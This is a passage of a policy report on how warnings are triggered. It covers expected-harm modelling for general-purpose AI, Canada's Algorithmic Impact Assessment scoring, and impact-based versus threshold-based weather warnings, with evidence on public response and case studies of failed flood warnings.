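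Experts also disagree about how best to build the models, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists. The disagreement is already a practical problem in Europe, where the code of practice for the AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this approach works for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in ways that hide the error.

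One proposal for estimating expected harm is to build separate scenarios and estimate the harm from each. Another is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network handles related events better and can incorporate new evidence, but large networks need many estimates, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates. Two competent teams could both follow the European code and report very different risks.

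### When the developer does the estimating

A developer may prefer a low estimate of harm, just as it may prefer a low test score, and the inputs are uncertain enough to allow one. In the cyber example, access for vetted customers adds $0.32 billion in expected harm a year, which is under $1 billion. If vetting worked only a quarter as well as assumed, the figure would be about $1.3 billion. The developer knows the most about how well its vetting works, and outsiders have no published measurements they could use to challenge its estimate.

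Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. Regulators could also demand the reasoning behind an estimate or produce their own, though this would take considerable expertise. Anterola and colleagues propose that auditors measure how often vetting accepts people it should reject, how often users get around safeguards, and how often criminals take over customers' accounts. Such audits would replace some of the most convenient assumptions with data. They wouldn't show how many people will attempt an attack, so part of the estimate would still rest on judgement.

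### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government uses a scoring method that binds its own departments without requiring probability estimates. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as people claiming benefits. Before deploying such a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

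The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Topics include the system's effects on people's rights and health, whether those effects are reversible, and what data the system uses. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score reduced by 15%. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

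| Level | Score | Official description | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% to 25% | Little to no impact | None |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate impact | At least one expert |
| III | 51% to 75% | High impact | At least one expert |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high impact | More than one expert expected |

The peer review requirements come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The level also affects other duties, including how much humans must be involved in decisions, but some duties, such as testing the system and consulting lawyers, apply at every level.

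Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, a 15% deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, the system gets no deduction and stays in Level III.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, so the result can bind a department without a dispute over probabilities. But the points don't measure expected harm. The questions about impact are worth 52 points and those about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible score for impact and no points for anything else would get 31% and count as having "moderate impact". Real systems would get some points elsewhere, but adding scores can still dilute a severe harm.

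Scores from different years may not be comparable either. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing work on benefit claims scored 30 points and was in Level I, with no peer review or notice required. Government of Canada results for another system, which selects claims to recalculate, show 27 points but Level II. Both would be in Level I on the current scale. The most likely explanation is that the departments used different versions of the questionnaire, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version had only 51 risk questions.

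There is little evidence on how accurately departments score themselves. Early on, only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board itself, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studies the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register, but many of those may fall outside the directive, so the two counts don't give a rate of compliance. It also notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. Independently rescoring even 20 published assessments would show more about the quality of the answers than these counts do.

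Departments that don't know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, which gives them an incentive not to find out. A department that would score 90 points with full information but can't answer questions worth 15 of them gets 75, or 44%, and its system falls from Level III to Level II. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra when it tightened security because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A law for AI developers could likewise give unknown answers the highest score. A company that had never measured how often criminals get past its vetting would then have to assume the worst until it did.

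## How do weather services decide a warning by impact?

Weather services judge likely harm every day, mostly without quantifying it. UK forecasters sort the expected damage and its likelihood into broad categories, then use a grid that combines the two to find the warning's colour. This lets them consider who and what is in a storm's path. But it requires local knowledge and records of past damage that many services lack, and forecasters can disagree about the same storm. The US National Weather Service adds damage labels to its warnings, but some of those labels depend only on wind speed or hail size.

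### Why services changed

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, began issuing its severe weather warnings in 1988, after a storm the previous October caused widespread damage. According to a Met Office style guide (2026), a 2004 law on civil emergencies and talks with emergency responders and the public led it to base warnings on impacts instead of weather thresholds. The Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised?* dates the switch to 2011. Chris Walsh, then its head of warnings, told Meteorological Technology International in 2024 that a forecast of 50 mph winds "could mean nothing" to the person hearing it.

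The United States moved toward impact-based warnings after a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011. The National Weather Service had warned the city more than a quarter of an hour ahead, but its review found that most of the residents it interviewed had not taken shelter at the first warning, and many had looked for confirmation first. The review recommended warnings that would help people tell a rare, violent storm from an ordinary one, and in 2012 offices in Kansas and Missouri began testing damage labels. Dave Bieger, an official at the service, told Meteorological Technology International that a huge tornado outbreak in April 2011 had also been pivotal.

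The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, published guidelines in 2015 encouraging other countries to adopt impact-based warnings, and a second part in 2021 on putting the method into practice. Geiger, Röösli and colleagues (2024), in *How to provide actionable information on weather and climate impacts*, quote the WMO's concession in the 2015 guidelines that forecasting damage is generally outside a meteorologist's remit. The WMO nevertheless argued in those guidelines that weather services may be best placed to do it if they work with others.

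### From a forecast to a colour

*Connecting Forecast and Warning* (Anderson, Rovins and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps in a typical impact-based system. The forecaster first works out what the weather will be, and then what it will do. The forecaster then judges whether this changes the current assessment enough to justify a new or different warning, and finally decides who needs to know and how to tell them.

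For the second step, Met Office forecasters use tables that describe four levels of impact for each type of weather. These are some of the entries for wind, from the Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*:

| Impact level | Examples for wind |
|---|---|
| Minor | Loose debris blows around, and driving is difficult on a few routes |
| Moderate | Some disruption to road, rail, air and ferry travel, and a few power cuts |
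| Significant | Flying debris endangers life, and slates come off roofs |
| Extreme | Roofs blow off, and power cuts are widespread and long |

The tables cover only direct effects, not consequences such as school closures and staff absences. The Met Office doesn't issue warnings when it expects only minor impacts.

The forecaster then judges how likely the impacts are and looks up the combination on the grid. The UK's flood forecasters use a similar grid, shown below from the Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* as of April 2026.

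| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

Only one of the 16 squares is red, while amber and yellow each cover several different situations. An amber flood forecast can mean that significant flooding is probable, or that severe flooding is possible but not expected. Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) note in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* that the Met Office's amber warnings have the same ambiguity, which they attribute to weighting consequences by likelihood, as an expected-value calculation does.

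The grid only approximates an expected-cost calculation. Suppose a significant flood would cost £10 million and a severe one £100 million, and that "medium" likelihood means 50% and "very low" means 5%. A medium chance of a significant flood and a very low chance of a severe one then both have an expected cost of £5 million, but the first is amber and the second is yellow. The difference may be sensible, because the centre often uses the second kind of forecast to give early notice of a flood that is still days away. Emergency planners can easily check their equipment and wait for the forecast to become more certain.

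The flood forecasts also describe a "reasonable worst case", taken from the upper range of what could happen. The centre says real floods will therefore often be less severe than the forecast. It would be wrong to count each of these milder floods as a false alarm, because the forecast didn't predict that the worst case would happen.

In October 2026, the Met Office and the UK's flood agencies adopted a common grid, partly to make their wording consistent. The flood forecasters had used "minor" for impacts close to what the Met Office now calls "moderate". Likelihood on the Met Office's grid now runs from low to very high, with a percentage beside each level. Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps* gives another reason for the new labels: Google's and Apple's systems classify alerts by the impact word and ignore the colour, so they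 had been putting British warnings in the wrong category.

A warning's colour can also trigger further steps. Under the Met Office's guidance, an app that notifies users of warnings must do so for every amber and red warning, but notifications for yellow warnings are optional.

### One wind speed, three results

The same wind can lead to different warning colours because its impact depends on where and when it blows. The Met Office says its forecasters consider factors including location, the time of year, week and day, the state of the ground and any local events. Suppose forecasters are almost certain that gusts will reach 55 mph in three places.

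- On an exposed Scottish island in January, buildings and ferry timetables are used to such winds. Forecasters expect minor impacts and issue no warning.
- In London on a Saturday in June, trees in full leaf catch more wind and the parks are crowded. Fallen branches will probably block some roads and railway lines. A high likelihood of moderate impacts makes the warning yellow.
- In a Yorkshire town, a storm two days earlier loosened roofs and cracked branches. Slates are now likely to come down in the streets. A high likelihood of significant impacts makes the warning amber.

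Under a fixed 60 mph threshold, neither London nor the Yorkshire town would get a warning. Under a 50 mph threshold, both would, and so would the island. Separate thresholds for each region would help, and Taylor and colleagues report that the wind speed needed for a UK warning already varies with local vulnerability and infrastructure. But with regional thresholds alone, the Yorkshire town would have the same threshold as it did a week earlier, before the storm weakened its roofs.

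The same amount of rain can also have different effects. Walsh's example was 30 millimetres falling in a couple of hours, which might have no effect on dry ground but could justify a warning on ground soaked by a winter of rain. The Met Office says the effects of dense fog often ease after the first day or so, even if the fog persists, as people and organisations adjust to it.

### American damage tags

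The US National Weather Service has no single scale for all hazards. It adds "tags" to the end of some warnings to indicate how much damage to expect. The government also uses the tags to help decide which warnings to send as Wireless Emergency Alerts, loud messages that people in the danger area receive on compatible phones without signing up.

| Type of warning | Damage tags above the basic warning | Which warnings go to phones |
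|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Considerable, catastrophic | All |
| Severe thunderstorm | Considerable, destructive | Destructive only |
| Flash flood | Considerable, catastrophic | Considerable and catastrophic |

Forecasters assign the thunderstorm tags, in use since August 2021, by wind speed and hail size, even though the tags' names suggest damage. A basic severe thunderstorm warning requires gusts of at least 58 mph or hail at least 1 inch across. The "considerable" tag requires 70 mph or 1.75 inches, and the "destructive" tag requires 80 mph or 2.75 inches, about the size of a baseball.

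The thunderstorm tags are criteria-based triggers with impact labels. A storm with 75 mph gusts heading for a packed outdoor concert gets the "considerable" tag and sets off no phone alert, while one with 85 mph gusts over nearly empty ranchland gets the "destructive" tag and sets off an alert to the few people there. The flash-flood tags rely more on a forecaster's judgement of the damage, with "catastrophic" reserved for floods that pose a severe threat to life.

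Geiger and colleagues describe a range of services that starts with the hazard alone, such as a map of wind speeds. The second step sorts the hazard into levels with fixed official thresholds. At the next step, a service might combine a rainfall forecast with the weak points of a sewage system, or a heatwave forecast with the number of vacant hospital beds in the affected area. The last step is a full assessment that combines hazard, exposure and vulnerability, for instance to map expected damage to buildings. The "destructive" tag belongs at the second step. The UK's grid is intended as a full assessment, but it relies on forecasters' judgement for much of what a computer model would calculate.

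The American numbers have a practical advantage because thunderstorms can become dangerous within minutes, and a forecaster can compare a radar estimate with a threshold much faster than they can assess the layout and condition of every town in the storm's path. Higher winds and larger hail also do more damage on average, so the tags carry some information about impact, but they can't reflect the circumstances of a particular place or time.

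### What forecasters need to know

A calculated impact forecast needs what Geiger and colleagues call a vulnerability function, which relates the strength of a hazard to the damage it does. Suppose records of past storms show that 50 mph gusts damage 0.1% of the roofs in a town, 60 mph gusts damage 0.5% and 70 mph gusts damage 2%. The town has 10,000 houses, and the forecast gives the three speeds chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected number of damaged roofs is:

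10,000 × (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 60

Two-thirds of the expected damage comes from 70 mph gusts, though they have only a 1-in-5 chance of occurring. Such storms are rare, so the service has the fewest records for estimating the damage rate that most affects the total. If 70 mph gusts actually damage 4% of roofs, the expected number of damaged roofs rises to 100.

Services need damage records both to build such a function and to check its forecasts. These records often belong to others, and Anderson and colleagues point out that impact data are frequently confidential, so a weather service needs an agreement with whoever holds them. They also warn against choosing a new forecasting system because it would have predicted the latest disaster, which typically leads to too many warnings and a loss of confidence in them.

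The Met Office relies on people to fill many of the gaps. A team of senior meteorologists issues the warnings, and advisers around the country keep in touch with the police, fire services and local councils. After a major storm, the advisers hold regional workshops to find out what damage it did, so that forecasters have a record to consult when a similar storm approaches. *Met Office Weather Warnings* (Clements, 2025) describes a service that runs day and night, covers eight types of weather up to seven days ahead, and gives the public and emergency responders the same warnings. A small weather service would struggle to staff such an operation, and most of the European services in the 2018–2019 survey had no impact models to use instead.

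More data won't remove all the uncertainty, because the hazard itself may be hard to predict. Geiger and colleagues say forecasts of damage from extreme wind may be accurate enough only a few days ahead, while some effects of temperature can be predicted a season in advance.

### Would two forecasters choose the same colour?

Forecasters using a fixed threshold can disagree only about the weather, but those issuing impact-based warnings can also disagree about the damage it would cause, how likely that damage is, and whether a warning would be useful.

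PreventionWeb's *Investigating the decision thresholds for impact-based warnings in South East Asia* describes exercises in which forecasters and stakeholders from Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines chose warnings for hypothetical impacts of varying likelihood. Each exercise covered either heavy rain or river flooding. The participants' choices generally matched those implied by existing impact tables. The researchers could compare forecasters with stakeholders only in the Philippines, where they found no evidence that the two groups used different thresholds.

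This is encouraging, but the participants had an easier task than a forecaster on duty. The exercise gave them the impacts and their likelihood, so they only had to turn the two into a warning level. Two forecasters who agree that probable, significant flooding deserves an amber warning can still disagree about whether tonight's rain will cause it. Choices can also match overall while a few people choose very differently, and finding no detectable difference between forecasters and stakeholders in one country doesn't establish that they agree. The researchers recommend checking warning thresholds regularly wherever services use the method.

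Anderson and colleagues, who include Met Office staff, report that once forecasters have settled on an account of a coming storm, they find it hard to give up, even when new data contradict it. This is one reason why warnings are especially likely to change when a new shift takes over. Anderson and colleagues also say that grid-based systems should arguably produce far more early warnings of unlikely events than they do. Forecasters hold some of these back because they think too many warnings would be counterproductive. A very low chance of severe flooding next week may be yellow on the grid, yet the forecaster may decide not to issue a warning for now. The trigger therefore depends on the forecaster's judgement as well as the published grid.

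Agencies differ, as individuals do. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) report in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that British agencies used and explained similar grids differently, which led to the common version. Their centre has also tested ensembles, which run a computer forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of 50 runs produce damaging floods, forecasters can start from a likelihood of 30% instead of a personal impression. That should make the likelihood axis more consistent, although someone still has to decide which floods count as damaging.

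### Why some services keep fixed thresholds

Some weather services think they have no legal authority to forecast damage, because the job belongs to another public body or to private firms. Geiger and colleagues add that services may worry about liability or their reputation if an impact warning is a false alarm. They suggest designing the warnings with the people who will use them and starting with general advice about possible impacts, which requires less data and checking than a formal warning.

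Fixed thresholds are also easier to automate and verify. Anyone with a reliable wind gauge can check whether gusts passed 60 mph, but checking whether a storm caused "some" or "widespread" disruption means collecting reports from councils, hospitals and railway companies, then judging which word fits. Anderson and colleagues think automation may suit warnings issued at very short notice.

A weather service can use both expected impacts and fixed thresholds for the same weather. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* describes the extreme heat warning as impact-based, but the Met Office defines a heatwave by a temperature threshold so that the media and public get consistent messages. It issues extreme heat warnings only when it expects significant or extreme impacts, so a town can have an official heatwave without a warning.

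## Do impact-based weather warnings make people act?

In experiments with imagined storms, people usually take a storm more seriously after reading what damage it may do, and in some experiments they also become slightly more willing to protect themselves. But when Swiss researchers sent real warnings to people's phones, describing the possible damage made no detectable difference to what people did. Nearly all of these studies compare different texts about the same storm, so they test a warning's wording. An impact-based trigger changes which storms people are warned about, and researchers have hardly studied how that affects behaviour.

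### More concern, but no more action

Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, reported a 2015 online survey of 1,364 people in New Zealand. Everyone imagined the same storm with strong winds. Half read a traditional warning about the expected wind speed, and half read a warning about the likely impacts. The people who read about impacts felt more threatened and concerned and had a better idea of what the storm might do, but they did not intend to take more action than the other group.

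*To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020), a doctoral thesis on weather warnings, gives more detail about the New Zealand results. People who read about impacts were less likely to say they would do nothing differently, and more likely to say they would check other sources. They were no more likely to choose protective actions, which were mostly modest steps such as driving carefully, securing loose items and avoiding outdoor work. Checking other sources is sensible if the storm is a day away, but it delays people's response when a tornado is minutes away, as in Joplin in 2011.

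Fear or concern does not necessarily lead people to act unless they also feel able to respond. Iacopini, Junge and colleagues found this in *Effective public health messaging for adverse weather events*, a review of research on heat, cold, floods and drought written to support Scotland's public health planning. The strongest predictors of protective behaviour included people's beliefs that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. Cost, housing conditions and physical capability can stop even people who recognise the danger from acting.

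In an example Weyrich cites from coastal India, villagers' decisions about whether to go to a cyclone shelter depended heavily on how comfortable they had found the shelters before and whether they had lost property to crime while their villages were empty. Describing the wind more vividly in a warning would not solve either problem.

### Four warnings for one hike

Including advice in a warning should help if people need to know what to do. *Evaluating the effectiveness of impact-based, extreme weather warnings and behavioural recommendations* (Weyrich, Scolobig and Patt, 2018) tested this in an online experiment with 1,121 people in Switzerland. Participants imagined walking in the Jura foothills and receiving a thunderstorm warning on their phones.

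The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions. All four predicted gusts above 120 km/h, hail 2 to 4 centimetres across and more than 50 millimetres of rain an hour. Two versions also listed possible impacts, such as flash floods, falling trees and landslides. Two included advice, such as keeping away from exposed trees and sheltering in a building or car. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that they would immediately break off the hike and look after their own safety.

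| Version of the warning | Average willingness to stop the hike |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.86 |
| Standard with advice | 3.95 |
| Impacts | 4.01 |
| Impacts with advice | 4.22 |

Readers of the fullest version scored 0.36 points higher than readers of the standard one, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader of the fullest version would be more willing to stop roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference. All four averages were close to 4, so people leaned towards stopping whichever version they read. The version explained less than 2% of the variation in their answers.

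Impact texts raised the average by 0.27 points in warnings that also gave advice and by 0.15 in warnings that didn't. With about 280 people in each group, a difference of 0.15 could be due to chance. Advice added 0.21 points to the impact version and 0.09 to the standard one. Advice may work better once people know what could happen to them, but the gap between 0.21 and 0.09 could also be due to chance.

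Advice did more than impact texts to help people understand how to respond. Average agreement that the warning made this clear was 3.83 for the standard version, 3.95 with impacts alone and 4.17 with advice alone. But after the researchers controlled for other factors, people who understood how to respond were no more willing to stop the hike. The best predictor of willingness to stop was concern for one's own safety, which was highest among people who had read both impacts and advice.

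This seems to conflict with the Scottish review, but stopping a walk takes little money or skill, so concern may be enough to make people stop. It is also possible that cautious people report more concern and more willingness to stop, whatever warning they receive.

The researchers also interviewed 16 people involved in Swiss hazard warnings. Some worried that so much information would overwhelm the public, but people in the experiment rated the longest version the clearest. The interviewees also said that many people mistakenly lower their shutters to protect their windows from hail, although hail damages metal shutters more often than glass. Advice could correct this mistake, and a warning that mentions hail damage without giving advice could even encourage it.

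### Stronger wording and a decision for a factory

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, ran two surveys in tornado-prone parts of the United States. They randomly varied how serious the consequences described in a tornado warning were and asked people what they would do. More serious consequences made people more likely to choose a protective action, up to a point. Beyond that point, the overall share choosing protection stopped rising, but fewer people chose to shelter where they were and more chose to leave home for somewhere they thought was safer.

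Ripberger and colleagues warn that leaving home can increase the danger in some severe storms. According to Weyrich, thousands of people fled their homes by car during tornado outbreaks in Oklahoma in 2013, despite years of messages about the risks of being in a vehicle during a storm. An evaluation that counts every protective action as a success could therefore miss harm done by very strong wording. Suppose 60 people in 100 would shelter at home and 20 would drive away after one warning, while 45 would shelter and 35 would drive after a more alarming one. Both warnings lead 80 people to act, but 15 more people drive after the second.

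Frightening language may not make people more likely to act. Weyrich describes a 2014 experiment in which Perreault and colleagues gave people ordinary or "scary" tornado warnings in television or radio form. The scary versions did not change what people intended to do, and people found the ordinary ones more credible.

Casteel (2016), in *Communicating Increased Risk*, asked participants to play a factory manager and rate how likely they were to shut the factory down and have employees take shelter from a tornado. Participants read the warning line by line and gave this rating at three points. At the first point, the impact-based and conventional warnings had given the same information, and ratings did not differ significantly. After the impact text appeared, its readers gave higher ratings. Weyrich reports that both warnings advised taking shelter, so the impact text had an effect beyond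 that of the advice. Undergraduates and graduate students in emergency management responded similarly.

This decision resembles one a company might face, since one person decides for many and a shutdown costs money. But the students had no production targets and no boss to answer to. Reading line by line may also have made them pay more attention than a real manager would. Casteel (2017) raised this concern in *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* and described a follow-up in which a more varied group read whole warnings about stronger tornadoes.

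### Real warnings on real phones

Participants in all of these experiments responded to imaginary storms. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) used real wind warnings from Wetter-Alarm, a Swiss weather app. From December 2018 to February 2019, the app randomly sent users either its standard text or the same text with a short list of impacts. For moderate warnings, the list included traffic delays, overturned objects and small falling branches. For severe warnings, it included traffic disruption, damage to individual buildings or roofs, and big falling branches. Both texts included advice, such as closing windows or avoiding forests.

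A link at the end of each warning led to a short survey. The researchers analysed 2,615 responses. To study behaviour, they focused on the 1,426 people who said the weather would put them at risk or disrupt their usual activities. About 61% of these people had already adapted or cancelled their activities, 30% planned to, and 9% were not changing anything. The researchers turned these answers into a five-point scale, from planning no action to having already cancelled activities or taken other protective steps.

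The impact text made no detectable difference to behaviour (p = 0.963, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for claiming an effect), and the study was large enough to make a substantial benefit unlikely. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Weyrich's thesis estimated the effect of the impact text at −0.04 points, with a margin of error that makes a benefit above about 0.1 points unlikely. That analysis held people's understanding of the warning constant, so it would leave out any benefit that came from better understanding, but the impact text had barely changed people's understanding.

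People who looked at the warning during the storm reported the strongest response, and those who looked more than six hours before it reported the weakest. People also responded more strongly to severe warnings than to moderate ones. Both effects were small. Timing explained about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and severity explained about 1%.

The scale may have exaggerated the effect of timing because it ranked every completed action above every plan. Someone who read the warning the night before and planned to cancel a mountain trip would score 3, while someone who read it during the storm and only adapted their activities, perhaps by driving more slowly, would score 4. People who read the warning early would tend to score lower even if they ended up safer. The researchers also did not assign reading times at random, so people who checked the app early may have differed from those who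 checked it late.

Research on tornado deaths also suggests that more warning time does not always help. Weyrich and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Simmons and Sutter, who found that warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, while earlier warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning.

### Why the results differ

Weyrich and colleagues suggest that people imagining a storm can calmly consider each detail, while people facing a real one may act quickly out of fear. If the standard warning is already frightening enough, a list of impacts adds little. They cite Dutch research on fire warnings sent to mobile phones, which found that emotions and the people around the recipient were the main predictors of the recipient's response.

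But the app experiment gives this explanation little support, because most people do not seem to have been very afraid. They scored only about 2.1 out of 5 on average for feelings such as anxiety. When asked whether the warning made them concerned for their safety, they averaged 2.0 with the standard text and 2.1 with the impact text. Averages on a similar question were higher in the hiking experiment, at 3.3 to 3.7, although those people only imagined a violent thunderstorm, while the app users had received a real wind warning. In the thesis's analysis, understanding and perception of the warning also predicted behaviour better than feelings did.

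The type of storm may matter more than whether it was real.

| Study | Event | Advice in both warnings compared | Effect of impact text on action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand survey | Imagined strong wind | No | No clear increase |
| Swiss hike, without advice | Imagined violent thunderstorm | No | 0.15 points higher, possibly chance |
| Swiss hike, with advice | Imagined violent thunderstorm | Yes | 0.27 points higher |
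| US factory experiment | Imagined tornado | Yes | Increase |
| Swiss app experiment | Real moderate or severe wind | Yes | None detected |

Both studies of wind found no clear increase in action, whether the storm was imaginary or real. This is perhaps because most people can already guess what a strong wind does to branches and traffic, while a description of what a tornado or violent thunderstorm does may tell them something new. No wind at the app's highest warning level occurred during the experiment, and Weyrich and colleagues acknowledge this could help explain the difference from earlier results. The thesis recommends impact texts with advice mainly for the most severe weather. The five comparisons measured action in different ways and are too few to confirm this pattern.

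The impact texts also differed in content. The hiking warning listed seven kinds of impact, while the app listed three, some of which overlapped with its standard advice. A reviewer of the app experiment noted that a warning about small falling branches added little to advice to watch out for falling objects, and the researchers added this to the study's limitations (*Point-by-point response to the reviews*, 2020). Both app warnings gave advice, but that alone does not explain why the impact text had no effect, because impact texts increased intended action in the hiking and factory experiments when both warnings gave advice.

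Some of the difference may also arise because people don't always do what they say they would. It is easy to say you would stop an imaginary hike, but cancelling a real trip may mean losing a deposit or disappointing friends. The app experiment came closer to measuring behaviour, though it still relied on what people said they had done. Its participants had also chosen to install a weather app and answer a survey about a warning, so they may have known enough about wind to need little explanation.

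### One trigger behind every text

These experiments tested the wording of a warning, not the rule for issuing it. Weyrich points out that adding descriptions of impacts to Swiss warnings would not change their trigger. A forecaster at MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, would still issue a warning when at least 70% confident of severe weather in the next 36 hours.

A different trigger could change how many warnings people get, how many are false alarms, and how many damaging storms come without a warning. Suppose a town of 1,000 households gets 20 warnings a year from a wind-speed trigger. Five of the 20 storms do damage, and half the households act on each warning. In total, households protect themselves from a damaging storm 5 × 500 = 2,500 times a year.

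An impact-based trigger might issue only 8 warnings and still cover all 5 damaging storms. If fewer false alarms raised the share of households that act to 60%, households would act 5 × 600 = 3,000 times across the damaging storms. But if the new trigger missed one of those storms, the total would be 4 × 600 = 2,400, slightly lower than under the old trigger. An experiment that shows each person one warning about one storm can't measure the effect of fewer false alarms or of a missed storm.

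Research on British warnings is somewhat more relevant to triggers because it covers the different combinations of impact and likelihood that lead to an amber warning. Taylor and colleagues found that, among amber warnings, those about severe but unlikely impacts produced the lowest concern, trust and intention to act. An expected-harm trigger deliberately includes such cases, so the public may largely ignore some of the warnings that a weather service adds by adopting one.

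People may also receive warnings based on different rules. In another experiment, Weyrich showed about 1,200 people in Switzerland pairs of warnings about the same rainstorm, as if from two weather services. The average intention to take protective action was 3.88 out of 5 when the warnings matched and 3.56 when they differed in both appearance and content. This 0.32-point difference is almost as large as the gain from adding both impacts and advice to the hiking warning. Differences in appearance alone also reduced intended action, while differences in content alone had no clear effect. If a national service switched to impact-based levels while private apps kept wind thresholds, conflicting warnings could cancel out much of the benefit of better wording.

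### What remains unmeasured

Some newer experiments still concern how warnings look. For example, in *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings*, Fields (2025) studied how people perceive different warning formats and respond to them emotionally.

In *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings* (2025), Potter, Kox and colleagues reported on three international workshops held in late 2022. More than 350 people from 52 countries registered, most of them scientists or forecasters. The researchers' list of open questions included how valuable impact-based warnings are compared with traditional ones, what weather services want the new warnings to achieve, and how to measure success.

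Participants in the workshops mainly defined success as saving lives, livelihoods and property, and as people taking appropriate action in time. They suggested comparing outcomes with and without impact-based warnings, tracking the movement of mobile phones and recording people's actions through an app. A weather service could make the comparison by introducing an impact-based trigger in some regions a year before others. It would need data from many storms to get a clear answer, since serious damage is rare and storms vary.

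Damage records alone would not be enough to judge a warning fairly, because a warning that people heeded can look like a false alarm, as Wapler and Sivle (2025) note in *How to best evaluate and communicate the value of severe weather warnings?* Suppose a flood would have ruined 100 cars on a low-lying street, but a warning persuaded the owners of 90 to move them. Insurance claims would cover only 10 ruined cars, which could make the warning look exaggerated. Researchers would also need to know how deep the water was and how many cars people moved.

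Wapler and Sivle also surveyed 66 experts on weather warnings and their communication. When asked to pick up to three statements about warnings that made most sense to them, 62% chose the statement that information on impacts adds value to the forecast. Wapler and Sivle connect this to Weyrich's finding in the hiking experiment that impact-based warnings made people more likely to protect themselves, but the app experiment in the same thesis found no such effect. On thresholds for issuing warnings, 35% of the experts thought their country issued too many yellow warnings, and 24% thought it issued too few red ones. These opinions about how often each level should appear don't show how the public responds when the trigger changes.

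Kumah's *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems* describes a systematic review of how well different types of early warning system work and what they cost. The review's call for studies closed on 31 March 2026. Kumah cites an estimate that warning people 24 hours before a hazard can reduce damage by 30%. The estimate is for early warnings in general, so it can't be used to choose between impact-based and criteria-based triggers.

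For the Scottish review, completed in December 2025, Iacopini and colleagues found only three studies with causal evidence on messages designed for vulnerable groups, such as older people. All three were about heat, and they showed that messages can change behaviour, improve health and reduce pressure on health services. When other policy measures supported the messages, behaviour could change even if people's awareness of the risk did not increase. Four studies of general heat campaigns and alerts had less consistent results, and some of the people most likely to need protection were less likely to act.

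## What do failed weather warnings show about each kind of trigger?

A weather warning can fail at several points. The forecast may be wrong, the trigger may set the warning level too low, the message may not reach people, or the people it reaches may not act. Only the second is a fault in the trigger. Four recent floods show these failures. In Valencia and Texas, the warnings left hours to act, and most of the failure came after they were issued. In Wales, forecasters predicted the rain well but underestimated the damage, so an impact-based trigger set the warning level too low. In Germany's Ahr valley, the highest river threshold was far too low to distinguish a serious flood from a catastrophic one, and officials also acted late.

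| | Ahr valley, July 2021 | Valencia, October 2024 | South Wales, November 2024 | Kerr County, Texas, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80 to 180 mm of rain in 48 hours; river peak of about 7 m | Torrential rain | Up to 150 mm of rain in a few places | Up to 178 mm of rain in places |
| What set the warning off | Thresholds for rain and river flow | Thresholds for rain | Low likelihood of medium impacts | Forecasters' judgement of likely damage |
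| When it came | Top weather warning on 13 July, 09:40; top flood forecast on 14 July, 17:17 | Red warning on 29 October, 07:36 | Yellow warning on 20 November, 11:01 | "Considerable" flash-flood warning on 4 July, 01:14 |
| Who had to act | District officials | Regional government | Councils and residents | County officials and residents |
| When they acted | Evacuation orders reached residents after 23:00 on 14 July | Phone alert at 20:11 | Several councils took only routine steps beforehand | Unclear |
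| Toll | 135 deaths | 229 deaths | 1 death, over 700 flooded properties across Wales | 119 deaths |
| What failed | Flood forecast, trigger and probably response | Response | Impact forecast and trigger | Delivery and response, in unclear shares |

### The highest threshold on the Ahr

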